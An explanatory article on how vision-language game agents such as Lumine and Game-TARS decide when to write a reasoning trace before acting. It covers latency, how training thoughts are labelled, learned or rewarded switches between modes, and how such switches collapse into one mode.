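# When vision-language game agents should reason before acting

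## What the agent decides at each step

A vision-language game agent is a program that plays a video game from the picture on the screen, using a model that handles both images and text. The model receives a frame of the game and produces a short string of text, which a small program on the gaming computer turns into key presses and mouse movements. The game responds, the agent captures a new frame, and the cycle starts again. Each cycle is a *decision step*, and fast agents complete five or more per second.

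At each step, some vision-language game agents can either write a few sentences about the situation and the plan before acting, called a *reasoning trace*, or send commands immediately, called *direct action*. Writing takes time, and most action games continue while the agent writes. An agent that never writes can respond quickly but has trouble changing its plan. The agent therefore has to decide when reasoning is worth the delay.

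The usual starting point is a *vision-language model* (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. When developers train a VLM to output actions for a game, a robot or a vehicle, it becomes a *vision-language-action model* (VLA). *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider definition, covering any model that generates actions from visual and linguistic input and builds on a large vision or language model. The survey, which deals mainly with robots, counts reasoning among eight kinds of "action token", the outputs that lead up to an executable command, and so treats a written thought as a stage in producing the action.

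Much of the evidence on games comes from two agents from the Chinese company ByteDance. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the agent in *Lumine* on Genshin Impact, a role-playing game set in a large 3D world, and it completed a five-hour storyline about as efficiently as human players do. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent trained on many games and on ordinary computer tasks. Both agents work from the screen image and use the keyboard and mouse.

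### Why writing takes time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It can read many tokens at once but must write them one at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Each token it writes therefore needs another pass through the network, unless a shortcut lets one pass produce several tokens. Lumine takes a single pass of 52 milliseconds (ms) to read the roughly 1,200 tokens that represent a new frame, then about 3 ms to write each token.

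A typical Lumine action is about 20 tokens long, and the human-written thoughts in its training data average 37. An agent that thinks before it acts may therefore generate almost three times as many tokens as one that only acts, and it cannot press a key until the thought is complete. This delay would not matter in many research environments, where the simulation pauses until the agent answers, but a commercial game like Genshin Impact keeps running while the agent thinks.

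### Direct action, stepwise reasoning and paired models

In the oldest arrangement, the agent maps its input directly to an action at every step, without written reasoning. An early example using keyboard and mouse is VPT (Video PreTraining), which OpenAI released in 2022 and which learned Minecraft from recordings of human play. In a table comparing game agents, *Lumine* lists VPT as running in real time and handling tasks that take a human about 20 minutes, but as unable to follow instructions or reason.

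Tan and colleagues found the weakness of this arrangement in their own model, Lumine. After a first round of training on recorded play alone, it dealt well with whatever was nearby, picking things up, talking to characters and fighting enemies. It struggled when it had to interrupt what it was doing, for instance to go to a particular place. To fix this, they trained it to follow written instructions, but then somebody has to write each new instruction, and nobody does that during a five-hour storyline. In the last round of training, a thought replaces the instruction in the input, so the model supplies its own instructions.

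At the other extreme, agents that use *stepwise reasoning* write a new trace at every step. The pattern comes from ReAct (2022), a prompting method in which a language model writes out some reasoning, takes an action, reads the result and reasons again. Early game agents that work this way include Voyager (2023), which plays Minecraft through a programming interface, and Cradle (2024), which uses the screen, keyboard and mouse. Cradle completed hour-long missions from the main story of Red Dead Redemption 2, sustaining purposeful play for far longer than direct-action agents had with keyboard and mouse. But *Lumine* classes neither Voyager nor Cradle as a real-time agent. When Tan and colleagues ran general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the Cradle framework, a reply could take 30 seconds, and they paused the game while the model worked, as Cradle does.

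Reasoning at every step adds delay, and much of the reasoning would also be redundant. *Game-TARS* models actions at intervals of 50 to 100 ms, and over 90% of the actions in its training sequences repeat the one before. A player holding down W to cross a field keeps the same plan for many steps, so a model that had to write out a plan at each step would mostly restate the last one. Tan and colleagues add that constant reasoning is prone to hallucination, meaning statements with no basis in the picture. These objections are much weaker when a game can be paused or waits for the player's turn, and reasoning at every step has the advantage that every action comes with some text attached.

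A third arrangement divides the work between a slow model that reasons and a fast one that acts. *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024) describes this arrangement for a sleep-coaching chatbot, which faces a problem similar to a game agent's because users do not want to wait for a full plan when they ask a question. A "Talker" answers the user at once, while a "Reasoner" works out plans and beliefs about the user and stores them in a shared memory. The Talker uses the most recent version in that memory, which may be out of date, but it can wait for the Reasoner when a question needs proper planning.

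Two game agents from November 2026 use versions of this division. In *Acting by Intent, Reacting by Sight*, the agent uses deliberative turns to examine screenshots, keep notes on how the game works and set up "reflexes". Each reflex consists of reference images and a short piece of code that detects an event. When the event occurs, a second prompt, run with thinking switched off, takes a small crop of the screen and returns either an action name or "NONE". In *AutoPILOT*, a general-purpose model with no special training writes small control programs during play, and this ordinary code fills the fast role of responding to the game.

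In *hybrid thinking*, a single model writes a trace at some steps and acts directly at others. *Game-TARS* calls its version sparse thinking. Traces are meant to appear at *critical transitions*, when the current plan is finished or no longer fits because a task is complete or a sudden danger has come up. The *switch* is whatever decides at a given step whether the model writes a trace or acts directly.

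Unlike a pair of models, the hybrid does not have to pass information between two systems. Tan and colleagues also point out, in the context of robots, that a slow and a fast model are hard to train together because each has to adjust to the other while the other is still changing. The hybrid's drawback is that it cannot send new commands until it finishes writing a trace. In a pair, the fast model can keep playing while the slow one reasons.

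### One step of Lumine

Lumine receives a frame every 200 ms, an interval Tan and colleagues chose to match human visual reaction time (roughly 200 to 250 ms). They resize each frame to 1280 by 720 pixels, which keeps the game's on-screen text legible. Lumine adds the frame to a record containing a general prompt, the most recent trace and up to 20 recent frames with their actions. The model that processes this record has 7 billion parameters and is built on Qwen2-VL, an openly available VLM.

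The first token the model then writes determines whether it reasons at that step. One special marker opens a thought and another opens an action. If the model opens a thought, it writes its reasoning trace, closes it, and then opens an action. If it opens an action first, it writes no trace at that step. Lumine learns to make this choice through ordinary next-token prediction, so it needs no timer, rule or second network. Other agents handle the choice differently. *Game-TARS*, for example, lists thinking as an action alongside pressing a key.

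Lumine samples its output at a temperature of 1, with no cut-off for unlikely tokens, so it draws each token at random in proportion to the probability the model gives it. For example, if the model gives the thought marker a probability of 30%, Lumine will stop to think in about three of ten identical moments and act directly in the other seven. In the annotated recordings it learned from when to think, thoughts came 3.2 seconds apart on average, or about one step in sixteen.

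Either way, the step ends with an action in the same format. It starts with three whole numbers for horizontal mouse movement, vertical mouse movement and scrolling. The movements are relative to the current position because the mouse in a 3D game usually turns the camera instead of pointing at a fixed target. Six groups of keys follow, separated by semicolons. Each group, called an *action chunk*, lasts 33 ms and names zero to four keys or mouse buttons, so the six together fill the 200 ms until the next step. A key stays down across consecutive chunks that list it and is released when a chunk leaves it out.

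*Lumine* gives this example: "92 0 0; Shift W; Shift W; Shift W; FW; FW; F". Since the format names keys separately, "FW" presumably means F and W together.

| Part of the string | Time within the step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 92 0 0 | 0–200 ms | The view turns right by 92 units, with no vertical movement and no scrolling |
| Shift W, three times | 0–100 ms | The character dashes forward |
| FW, twice | 100–167 ms | Shift comes up, W stays down and F goes down |
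| F | 167–200 ms | W comes up, so the character stops; F stays down |

Tan and colleagues explain that in this action the character dashes towards a treasure chest on the right, stops, and tries to open it. The turn is spread over the whole 200 ms, so the character runs in a slight curve. The three chunks containing F produce one press of about 100 ms; if the middle chunk had left F out, the game would have registered two presses. The agent chooses the whole action from a single frame, so it presses F without having seen whether it reached the chest and can't correct a mistake until a later step.

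The gaming computer can carry out each chunk as soon as a semicolon closes it, while the model writes the next. The format also helps keep the output short because each key takes only one token. Tan and colleagues preferred plain key names to a special set of action codes partly because a model trained on a lot of text has already learned something about what "Shift" and "W" do.

### The policy as a formula

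A *policy* is the rule by which an agent goes from what it has seen to what it does next. For a hybrid agent it gives a probability to every combination of trace and action, and it has two factors:

p(trace, action | history) = p(trace | history) × p(action | history, trace)

The vertical bar means "given". History covers the frames up to and including the current one, plus the earlier traces and actions still in the agent's record. The first factor is the probability of writing a particular trace, and the second is the probability of an action after that trace. The trace may be empty. In Lumine, the probability of an empty trace is the probability that the first token opens an action, so the first factor already includes the switch.

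The earlier designs are special cases of this formula. The trace is always empty for an agent that only acts directly and never empty for one that reasons at every step. Unlike VPT, a hybrid agent can use earlier reasoning when it acts directly. When Lumine writes nothing new, its action still depends on its last trace, which remains in the history. A direct action in the middle of a journey can therefore carry out a plan that the model wrote several seconds earlier.

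In text versions of *Lumine*, the action term in the corresponding equation, numbered (1), depends on earlier frames, traces and actions, but not on the current step's trace. Taken literally, this would make the current trace and action independent once the history is fixed. Writing "go back, the bridge is out" would not make the model any less likely to walk onto the bridge. But the surrounding prose describes reasoning that "guides the subsequent action generation", and in the paper's output format the current trace is already in the model's context when it begins the action.

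If conversion to text turned "less than or equal to" into "less than", the current trace would disappear from the action term, which would explain the difference. The same error would explain why the equation also omits the current frame, even though the sentence introducing the equation includes it. Only the version with the current trace in the action term fits the system Tan and colleagues describe.

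Even in that version, the formula allows the trace to affect the action but does not require it to. A model could learn to give nearly the same probabilities to its actions whatever the trace contains, and the equation would still hold. Experiments have to measure how strongly the second factor depends on the trace.

### What depends on the choice

Whether the agent reasons before acting affects how well it plays. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark for game agents, describes reasoning as often necessary for reading the scene accurately and choosing well, particularly in long tasks where the agent has to keep track of subgoals. It also warns that the time spent reasoning can make an agent play worse. More reasoning is therefore not always better, even if only the score matters.

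Besides slowing the agent, a delay can make an action miss its *control deadline*, the time by which it must arrive for play to continue without a gap. Lumine runs on a 200 ms cycle. Its first keys are ready after about 114 ms on a direct step and 234 ms on a step with a reasoning trace, so a trace leaves the character idle for a moment. Tan and colleagues saw no noticeable effect on the smoothness of play, which they attribute to how seldom Lumine reasons. If it produced a trace at every step, its average step would miss the deadline. Latency is a much more serious problem for agents that are slower to begin with. *AutoPILOT* cites an earlier benchmark, VideoGameBench, which found latency to be a major cause of failure among vision-language models.

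The choice also determines what an observer can see. Someone who reads only the action string from the example learns that the character turned right, ran and pressed F, but not that there was a treasure chest. A trace could have mentioned the chest and the reason for opening it. But if Lumine writes traces about as often as its annotators did, roughly fifteen steps in sixteen have no new trace, and the observer has to interpret them using the last one written. If the situation has changed since then, that trace may describe a plan that no longer fits what the agent is doing.

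## Finding and labelling the moments that call for reasoning

An agent like Lumine learns when to reason by imitating examples. Its developers divide recordings of people playing into steps, each pairing a frame with the player's next inputs, and add written thoughts to some of the steps. The model learns to write a thought first at steps that have one and to act directly at the rest. If the developers overlook a moment that needed thought, the model learns to act there without reasoning.

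The recordings show what players did, which is often a poor guide to what they were thinking. A player who keeps pushing the same object, for example, could be experimenting, carrying out a known solution or persisting in a mistake (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*). For Lumine, annotators wrote the thoughts after watching the recordings. For Game-TARS, players spoke their thoughts during play. Later in training, the developers used the model itself to look for steps where acting without thinking was not enough.

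### Annotation after play

Tan and colleagues recruited experienced players to annotate 27 videos, 15 hours in all, of people playing the first act of Genshin Impact's main story. The annotators worked through consecutive ten-second clips, each with 50 frames (one every 200 ms) and a log of the player's inputs. They picked out the frames where the player seemed to be making a decision and wrote a first-person thought for each. This produced about 15,000 thoughts.

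A frame qualified as a *keyframe* under any of these criteria:

- The player has several options, for example at a fork in the road or in an inventory screen full of items and buttons.
- Something noticeable changes and the player has to respond, as when a mission ends, new instructions arrive or danger appears.
- The player's current line of thought is complete or no longer fits, so the player needs a new goal.

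The criteria go beyond critical transitions, because a fork in the road counts even if the plan still holds. There is a little independent evidence that models reason more at such moments. *Reason to Play* (2026) tracks the length of the language model DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning traces at each of the first 210 steps of a game called BAIT. The traces were long at the start of each attempt and when the model met a new kind of interaction, and they got shorter during routine play. This is only one run of one model, but it fits the criterion about noticeable changes.

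Every thought has three parts: a short summary of what just happened, a reading of the current scene, and the next move. An invented example is: "The slimes are gone, so the road is clear. The quest marker is on the left, behind a ruined wall. I'll go round the wall and keep following the marker."

The annotation rules also excluded insignificant actions, such as switching characters while running. In a fight, annotators did not comment on every attack, and "eliminate the enemies" was enough unless an important combat mechanic was involved. Thoughts had to be more than one second apart, and each was meant to guide the next 5 to 20 seconds of play.

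In practice the annotators wrote more often than that. The average gap between thoughts was 3.2 seconds, so a typical thought guided play for less than five seconds before the next one replaced it. This may be because the opening act of a game is full of tutorials, dialogue and new instructions. If so, Lumine learned how often to reason from an unusually busy part of the game, and may reason more often than quieter parts require.

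The annotators also had to place each thought before the key press it led to, because a thought placed later would teach the model to comment on things it had already done.

This rule puts the thought in the right place, but it can't ensure that the thought matches what the player was thinking. The annotator has seen the clip and the input log, so they know what the player is about to do. *Game-TARS* describes accurately reconstructing a player's real-time thinking as nearly impossible. An experienced annotator can supply a good reason for turning left at a fork, but the player may have had a different reason or none. A good reason may be enough for training an agent to play well, but it is weaker evidence of how people decide.

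Tan and colleagues removed 95% of idle actions from the data for the first round of training, but they kept the idle moments in these recordings so that Lumine would learn to wait when a decision calls for it.

The recordings probably contain few examples of players who are badly stuck, since most people find their way through an opening chapter. In the evaluation runs, Tan and colleagues added a rule that forced Lumine to reason whenever it had gone more than 100 steps, or 20 seconds, without doing so. They found that this helped it get unstuck. The labels had not fully taught it to detect when it was making no progress.

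Human annotation is also expensive. The 15 annotated hours are less than 1% of the 1,731 hours of play in Lumine's first round of training. *ZETA* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead used language models to annotate about 1,200 hours of Grand Theft Auto V. The models search windows of up to ten seconds for a point that needs a new judgment, such as choosing a route or responding to an obstacle. If they find one, the agent learns to write the thought at that point. If they find none, they write an updated thought at the end of the window, which the agent receives as background for later steps but does not learn to produce. Where the plan continues, the agent learns to write an empty thought.

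This arrangement keeps the background plan up to date without teaching the agent that every update calls for reasoning. But the labelling models may look up to three seconds ahead in the recording to clarify the player's plan, so a thought can draw on events the player had not yet seen.

*Player-1* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided that kind of hindsight. Its labelling model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, received the current and earlier frames but nothing later. The model did still receive the recorded action, which it had to justify, and it wrote a thought for each of the 295,097 turns in the data, each 200 ms long. *Apprentice* (2026) likewise had a model give a concise reason for each action after an episode had ended. Because both label every action, their labels can teach an agent what to write but not when to write it.

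### Thinking aloud during play

For Game-TARS, ByteDance's developers asked players to say what they were thinking as they played, covering at least three key moments a minute. *Game-TARS* lists 127 billion tokens of this training data, from 500 games. The developers objected to reconstructed thoughts, but they also used 45 billion tokens of recordings to which a model had added reasoning afterwards.

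A recording program captured the screen, the keyboard and mouse input, and the player's voice at the same time. Speech-recognition software turned the voice into text, and a language model removed noise and made the text more coherent. The resulting transcript is closer to the player's thinking than an annotator's guess, but it isn't a verbatim record.

The next step was to align the inputs with the frames. Delays in the recording system gave each input a slightly later timestamp than the frame it belonged to. For example, the log might pair a press of the jump key with a frame in which the character is already in the air. A model trained on such pairs can learn to recognise a jump in progress, which is much easier than deciding to jump. A model that infers an action from its effects is called an *inverse dynamics model*. It would be of little use in live play, where the effects don't exist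 until the agent has acted.

The developers corrected the delay by tracking the mouse cursor in the video with a vision model and comparing its path with the mouse movements in the log. If the cursor moves right on the screen at 10.0 seconds and the log records the movement at 10.1, the logged inputs need to shift 0.1 seconds earlier. Lumine's recordings had a larger error because the video and input recorders took different amounts of time to start. Tan and colleagues found gaps of 0.8 to 2 seconds, equal to four to ten of Lumine's steps, and trimmed the recordings so that the video and inputs started together.

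Next, Game-TARS merged all the inputs between two frames into a single action, or recorded a *no-op* if the player did nothing. It then moved each thought to the later action that it best explained. If a player says "I'll take the bridge" two seconds before turning towards it, for example, the thought belongs at the turn. Game-TARS also required a thought at the start of every sequence to state the plan, and another at the end to sum up.

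Three thoughts a minute is a low minimum. Lumine's annotators averaged about 17.

In a later round of training, the developers noticed that some players had stopped playing while they talked, which left a large amount of reasoning attached to no-ops. A model that imitates these recordings learns to think and then do nothing, which is especially unhelpful for an agent that already loses time writing its reasoning. The pauses also make idle steps hard to interpret. An idle step in Lumine's data may well mean that the player was waiting for something in the game, whereas in these recordings the player may only have been finishing a sentence.

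*Game-TARS* also reports that many of the thoughts, both the spoken ones and those that models wrote afterwards, were too abstract to guide the next action. A player might naturally say "I should be careful here", but that does not determine which key to press.

Thinking aloud also misses some of a player's reasoning. Liu and colleagues recorded 64 people thinking aloud while they worked out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games. The instructions put detailed talk ahead of speed, and an on-screen reminder appeared if a player went quiet. Even so, the players did not voice every change in their thinking, and sometimes an insight came out only as an interjection. Action games leave even less time to talk. A sudden attack should invalidate a plan, but the player has to respond before explaining anything.

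### Detection by failure

In the later round of training, the Game-TARS developers used the model's own errors to decide where reasoning belonged. They instructed Game-TARS to produce only actions and ran it over recorded play. At each step it received the current frame and the earlier frames and actions, and predicted what the player would do next. Any step where it got the player's action wrong became a candidate for reasoning. In slightly simplified notation:

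S = { t : I(predicted action at t = player's action at t) = 0 }

Here t is the step number, and S is the set of steps that need a thought. The idea is that a quick reaction was not enough at these steps. The indicator function I equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

The next stage supplies the thoughts by *rejection sampling*, which means generating candidates and discarding those that fail a test. For each step in S, the model writes a candidate thought from the current frame and then predicts an action using that thought. The developers apply this rule:

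keep the thought if and only if I(action predicted with the thought = player's action) = 1

Suppose a player dodges left when an enemy charges, but the action-only model predicts that the player will keep running, so the step goes into S. If the model is then given the thought "I should be careful here", it might still keep running, and the developers would discard the thought. They would keep "An enemy is charging from the right, so I'll dodge left", because with that thought the model dodges left. This test removes many of the vague thoughts from the earlier data.

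When the player repeats an action over many steps, the accepted thoughts tend to repeat too, so the developers merge them and keep only the one at the first step. A language model then rewrites the remaining thoughts to make them shorter and clearer. The developers also control the *density* of reasoning, the share of steps that have a thought, to bring it closer to what *Game-TARS* calls a natural human cognitive rhythm.

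The final placement of thoughts may depend heavily on the later filtering, merging and density control. In a separate experiment on how to weight repeated actions in training, two versions of the model predicted the player's action correctly on 47% and 59% of recorded steps. If the action-only model in the selection stage was about as accurate, it would have mispredicted between 41% and 53% of steps. Lumine's annotators put a thought on only about 6%, so a rule that marks close to half of all steps would not make reasoning similarly sparse by itself.

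### What a missed action means

One way to find moments that call for reasoning is to look for where a model fails to predict the player's action. This requires no annotators and ties reasoning to a measurable need, but a model can also fail for reasons unrelated to a lack of reasoning.

Several actions may have been equally good. Even a model that knew exactly how often players choose each action could do no better than predict the most common one, and it would still miss at this rate:

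miss rate = 1 − probability of the most common action

If half of all players pass a rock on the left and half on the right, the model will mispredict a player's choice half the time. With three equally common actions, it will be wrong two times in three. More reasoning can't help it predict which action a particular player chose.

Many such choices are trivial. Taken literally, the formula counts a mouse movement of 88 units as a miss if the player moved 92. The player may also have made a mistake. Tan and colleagues note that people exploring an open world wander, act inefficiently and sometimes do confusing things. If the model predicts a better action than the player's, the step still goes into S, and rejection sampling then looks for a thought that leads to the player's mistake.

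This objection doesn't apply to every case. Lumine's annotators deliberately marked forks in the road, where more than one option may be good. Choosing a route commits the player for several seconds, and a written decision could stop an agent from switching routes halfway. It is useful to distinguish choices that shape the next stretch of play from those that make no lasting difference, but a one-step comparison treats them alike.

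Picking out the steps that the model predicts wrongly can also miss a moment that matters. For example, the game may give the player a new goal that lies straight ahead. The player keeps holding W and the model correctly predicts W, so the step stays out of S even though the plan has changed.

Another problem with rejection sampling is that it tests only the action. At the rock, the thought "the left side is shorter" can lead to the player's action and pass the test even if both sides are the same length. Repeated attempts make this more likely. If each candidate has probability q of leading to the player's action, at least one of n independent candidates passes with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. With q at 50% and four candidates, that is about 94%, so the developers would almost always find a thought to keep, even at steps where there was nothing to work out.

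A stricter filter could compare the probability of the player's action with and without the thought, and keep only thoughts that raise it substantially. This would remove thoughts that passed by luck, but not the false claim about the shorter path, because that claim does make a left turn more likely. The filter selects for functional reasoning, but testing whether the finished agent's traces drive its actions requires intervening on the traces.

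Work outside games suggests other signals. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026), a paper on text-based agents, combines language models' judgments with the agent's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probabilities over the possible outputs, to select which reasoning steps to keep as text. Where the agent is confident, the reasoning moves into a hidden, non-text form. Entropy doesn't depend on what one particular player did, but it too will be high when several options are equally good. The pipeline also includes a critic, which the Game-TARS filter lacks, to judge whether the remaining text is enough for someone to follow the agent's decisions.

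*Counterfactual VLA* (2025), a driving study, requires a labelling model to diagnose and correct prediction errors using only what is visible in the video. This is a stricter requirement than a mismatch alone, because the model must point to visual evidence of what was wrong. Recognising an unsafe driving manoeuvre is also easier than deciding which of two paths around a rock a game player should have taken.

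*Game-TARS* compares sparse thinking with reasoning at every step and with no reasoning. This comparison varies how much the agent reasons, but does not test whether missed actions are a better guide than human annotation or speech to the moments that call for reasoning.

### The same 20 seconds under each procedure

To illustrate the differences, the table gives plausible labels for five events in an invented 20-second stretch of play (100 steps of 200 ms). The player is carrying a letter to a lighthouse and runs along a path for most of that time.

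| Event | Annotation after play | Thinking aloud | Detection by failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s: the path splits around a pond; both sides are equally long and the player goes left | A thought just before the turn, with a reason for going left | No thought; the player turns without comment | The model predicts right, a miss; "the left side is shorter" leads to a left turn and stays |
| 7 s: the player glances at a waterfall | No thought; the glance is insignificant | No thought | A miss, but no candidate leads to the same mouse movement, so no thought stays |
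| 10 s: a message briefly tells the player to see a ferryman, who is further along the same path | A thought with the new goal | The player says the new goal aloud, but stops for two seconds to do so | No thought; the model and the player both keep running |
| 14 s: a boar charges and the player dodges | A thought just before the dodge | The player shouts, and explains only afterwards | The model predicts running, a miss; "a boar is charging, dodge" leads to the dodge and stays |
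| 19 s: the player reaches the ferryman and presses F to talk | No thought; the current plan covers this | No thought | The model predicts running on, a miss; "there's a man by the boat, talk to him" leads to F and stays |

Annotation after play places thoughts most sensibly here, with three a few seconds apart. Its weak point is the pond, where the annotator has to write a reason for going left even though the player had none. An agent trained on such annotations may learn to give confident explanations for arbitrary choices. Detection by failure produces the same kind of explanation there.

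Thinking aloud yields one good thought, which contains the player's own new goal. But it also made the player stand still for two seconds, which added ten no-op steps to the recording. This does little harm if the developers can move the thought to the step where the player starts running again. Otherwise, the agent learns to respond to a new instruction by standing still. The explanation of the boar is harder to use because it comes after the dodge, and the developers move thoughts only to later actions.

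Detection by failure also keeps three thoughts, but none mentions the new instruction. The missing goal causes a wrong prediction only at 19 seconds, when the player stops and the model predicts more running. By then the message has gone from the screen, and a thought about a man by a boat is enough to produce the right key. An agent trained on these labels would learn to reason when it reaches the ferryman, nine seconds after the message that made him the goal. It would also learn to write nothing when the message appears, so the last thought in its record would still name the lighthouse as its destination.

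## Building the switch between reasoning and direct action

There are no labels during play, so the system has to use only what is available at that moment to choose between writing a trace and acting directly. In Lumine and Game-TARS, the model itself makes this choice at every step. Researchers working on robots, navigation and question answering have tried other methods, most of which choose much less often.

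| What makes the choice | Signal | How often | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, trained mainly by imitation | Recent frames and the model's own record | Every step | Games, navigation, robots |
| The model, rewarded for picking the better mode | The question | Once per question | Text |
| A separate gate | How unfamiliar the scene and instruction are | Once per task | Robot arms |
| A person | The person's own judgment | Once per task | Robot arms |
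| A vote among quick answers | Whether enough of the answers agree | Once per question | Still images |

### Learning the choice by imitation

A model that learns to switch by imitation usually chooses between reasoning and acting by generating a single token, as in Lumine. This adds almost no delay because the model has to write an opening marker anyway. The choice can also use everything the model has extracted from the scene.

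But the probability of the thought marker reflects how often annotators wrote a thought in similar situations, which may differ from how much a thought would help. Thoughts are also rare in the training data, so the method the agent uses to choose a token matters. Suppose a model doesn't distinguish important moments from others and gives the thought marker a probability of 16% at every step. With Lumine's random sampling, it will sometimes think, but if it always picks the most likely token, it never will.

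Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *VLingNav*, trained a similar switch for a robot that searches for objects and follows people. At each step, their model writes a marker that turns thinking on or off. If thinking is on, it writes its reasoning and a short summary of its surroundings, and keeps the summary in memory for later steps. A larger vision-language model wrote the thoughts for the training data, covering about 472,000 of 2.9 million steps, or roughly one in six.

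The finished model reasons at only 2.1% of steps. Always picking the likelier marker could cause this drop, but so could the last stage of training, in which the model practises in a simulator. There it learns from its own successful attempts and from an expert program that takes over when the robot gets stuck or fails. This stage uses *reinforcement learning*, which makes choices more likely when they lead to a higher reward. The reward depends on the outcome of the task, with no separate reward for choosing well between reasoning and acting, so the switch still depends mainly on imitation.

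Wang and colleagues compared this switch with simpler rules in simulation. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| When the model reasons | Share of steps | Finding a named object | Following a person among distractors | Finding an object from a photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 36.2 | 62.7 | 56.3 |
| Every step | 100% | 25.3 | 59.8 | 19.6 |
| Every 5th step | 20% | 42.5 | 68.5 | 48.2 |
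| Every 20th step | 5% | 39.7 | 66.2 | 51.3 |
| When the switch chooses | 2.1% | 50.1 | 67.6 | 60.8 |

Reasoning on a timer, at every fifth step, was slightly better than Wang and colleagues' switch for following a person, although they describe the switch as the best on every benchmark. The switch was clearly better on the other two tasks, even though it reasoned less often than either timer. In the photo task, reasoning on a timer was worse than never reasoning, so reasoning at the wrong moment seems to hurt performance as well as waste time.

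The model in the "never" row also never writes a summary, so it loses its written memory as well as its reasoning. In a separate test, a version that kept only visual memory found the named object in 45.2% of attempts, 4.9 points below the full system. Never reasoning lowered the success rate by 13.9 points, so the loss of written memory probably explains only part of that drop.

OneTwoVLA, a model for controlling robots, can both act and reason, and it decides for itself when to reason. Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026) explain in *Act, Think or Abstain* that the model learned to do this from synthetic reasoning data and can recover from mistakes in the middle of a task. They object that this ties the ability to one model, so a different robot policy would have to be retrained to gain it.

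### Rewarding the choice

Imitation can teach a model to recognise the kind of input that usually comes with reasoning, even when reasoning isn't needed. *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* (2025) describes language models that were first trained on 1.7 million text examples, in which mathematics, code and science questions came with reasoning and simple everyday queries came with direct answers. A model could therefore do well in training by learning to reason about every mathematics question.

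The developers then tested whether the models chose the right mode on a set of math problems. They counted the mode with the higher average score as right, or the one with the shorter response if the scores were about equal. After imitation, the model with 7 billion parameters chose the right mode only 34.2% of the time, below the 50% expected from choosing between the two at random. It reasoned a great deal on both easy and hard problems.

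To correct this, the developers used a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the choice of mode directly. For each question, the model writes an equal number of responses with and without thinking. A fixed rule scores answers to questions with a definite solution, and a separate reward model scores the rest. Thinking wins the comparison if:

average score with thinking > average score without thinking + δ

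The margin δ (delta) favours direct answers, and the developers set it to 0.2. In an invented example where responses with thinking average 0.8 and direct ones 0.7, direct answering wins because 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, which is more than 0.8. Thinking would win if its average rose to 0.95.

Every response in the winning mode gets a mode reward of 1, and every response in the other mode gets 0. Training compares each mode reward with the group average and applies the result only to the marker that selects the mode. The winning mode's marker therefore becomes more likely for that kind of question. A separate reward of 1 goes to the best response within each mode, so the model keeps improving at both thinking and answering directly.

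After this training, the larger model chose the right mode 71.9% of the time. A smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from 41.4% to 54.4%. On the mathematics problems, the larger model reasoned less as training went on, while the smaller one reasoned more, presumably because it could solve fewer problems directly. When a model should reason therefore depends partly on the model, and annotations of what human players needed to think about may not suit it. Failure-based labels like those for Game-TARS have an advantage because they come from the model's own mistakes.

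The mode reward is still a crude measure of whether a thought was worthwhile. A narrow win counts as much as a large one, and the margin is the same whether the thought is 50 words long or 5,000. That may be acceptable for a chatbot, but in a game that keeps running, a longer thought delays the agent's next action more, and the reward would have to account for that delay.

### How a switch collapses into one mode

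A switch has collapsed when it chooses the same mode almost regardless of the situation. This can happen because the reward leaves out one side of the trade-off. If the reward counts only success and the game waits for the agent, thinking carries no penalty, so even a small, rare benefit will push the model towards thinking at every step. A large penalty for each token pushes it towards always acting directly, because skipping a thought saves tokens immediately, while the benefit of a good plan may appear only many seconds later.

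Collapse can also happen because the model stops trying one of the modes. Suppose it thinks in 1% of attempts, and the training method compares attempts in groups of eight. The chance that a group contains no thinking is 0.99^8, or about 92%. Those groups provide no evidence about whether thinking would have helped. If the few attempts with thinking happen to go badly, the model will think even less, and the evidence will become scarcer. Direct action can disappear in the same way from a model that nearly always thinks.

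Large hybrid-reasoning models were trained to avoid this problem by trying both modes equally often on every question. Training began with imitation so that the model could already use both modes when reinforcement learning started. Equal sampling keeps providing evidence about both modes, but it can't correct a badly chosen reward. Increasing the margin by which thinking had to outscore a direct answer moved the model towards direct answers, and a large enough margin would make thinking lose every comparison.

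VLingNav has a weaker safeguard. Its last training stage combines the reward with continued imitation, which should limit how far the switch can move from its labels. Lumine forces a thought after 100 steps without one, which guards against never reasoning but doesn't stop the model from reasoning too often.

### Game agents trained by reinforcement learning

Two game agents from 2026 learned much of their skill through reinforcement learning. Neither switches between reasoning and direct action, since one reasons at every step and the other never does.

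In *Odysseus*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to play Super Mario Land. At every turn, the model describes the screen, reasons about what to do and then names the buttons to press. The emulator then applies those buttons for a fixed number of frames, so a long reasoning trace doesn't use up game time. The reward is the distance Mario moves forward in each turn. Across the five training levels, the model's average progress was about 1,512 units, up from 270 before training.

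This shows that reinforcement learning can work when the agent reasons at every turn for more than 100 turns, but it gives no evidence of when the agent could have skipped the reasoning. If Shi and colleagues added a switch without changing the reward, the agent would have an incentive to act directly only where reasoning made its actions worse.

The Minecraft agent in *GROW* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is prompted to output only actions, four at a time and 50 ms apart. Even so, it outperformed Game-TARS in a test of more than 800 tasks, completing 59.6% of navigation and mining tasks (compared with 50.4% for Game-TARS), 68.4% of crafting and smelting tasks (compared with 39.1%), and 49.0% of combat tasks (compared with 38.1%).

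The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two agents also had different training. The tasks are mostly short, such as killing one kind of creature or making one item, and the instruction stays the same throughout. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their agent has no memory module and mainly performs such single tasks. A plan has few chances to become outdated in tasks like these, so they are the kind where direct action should do best.

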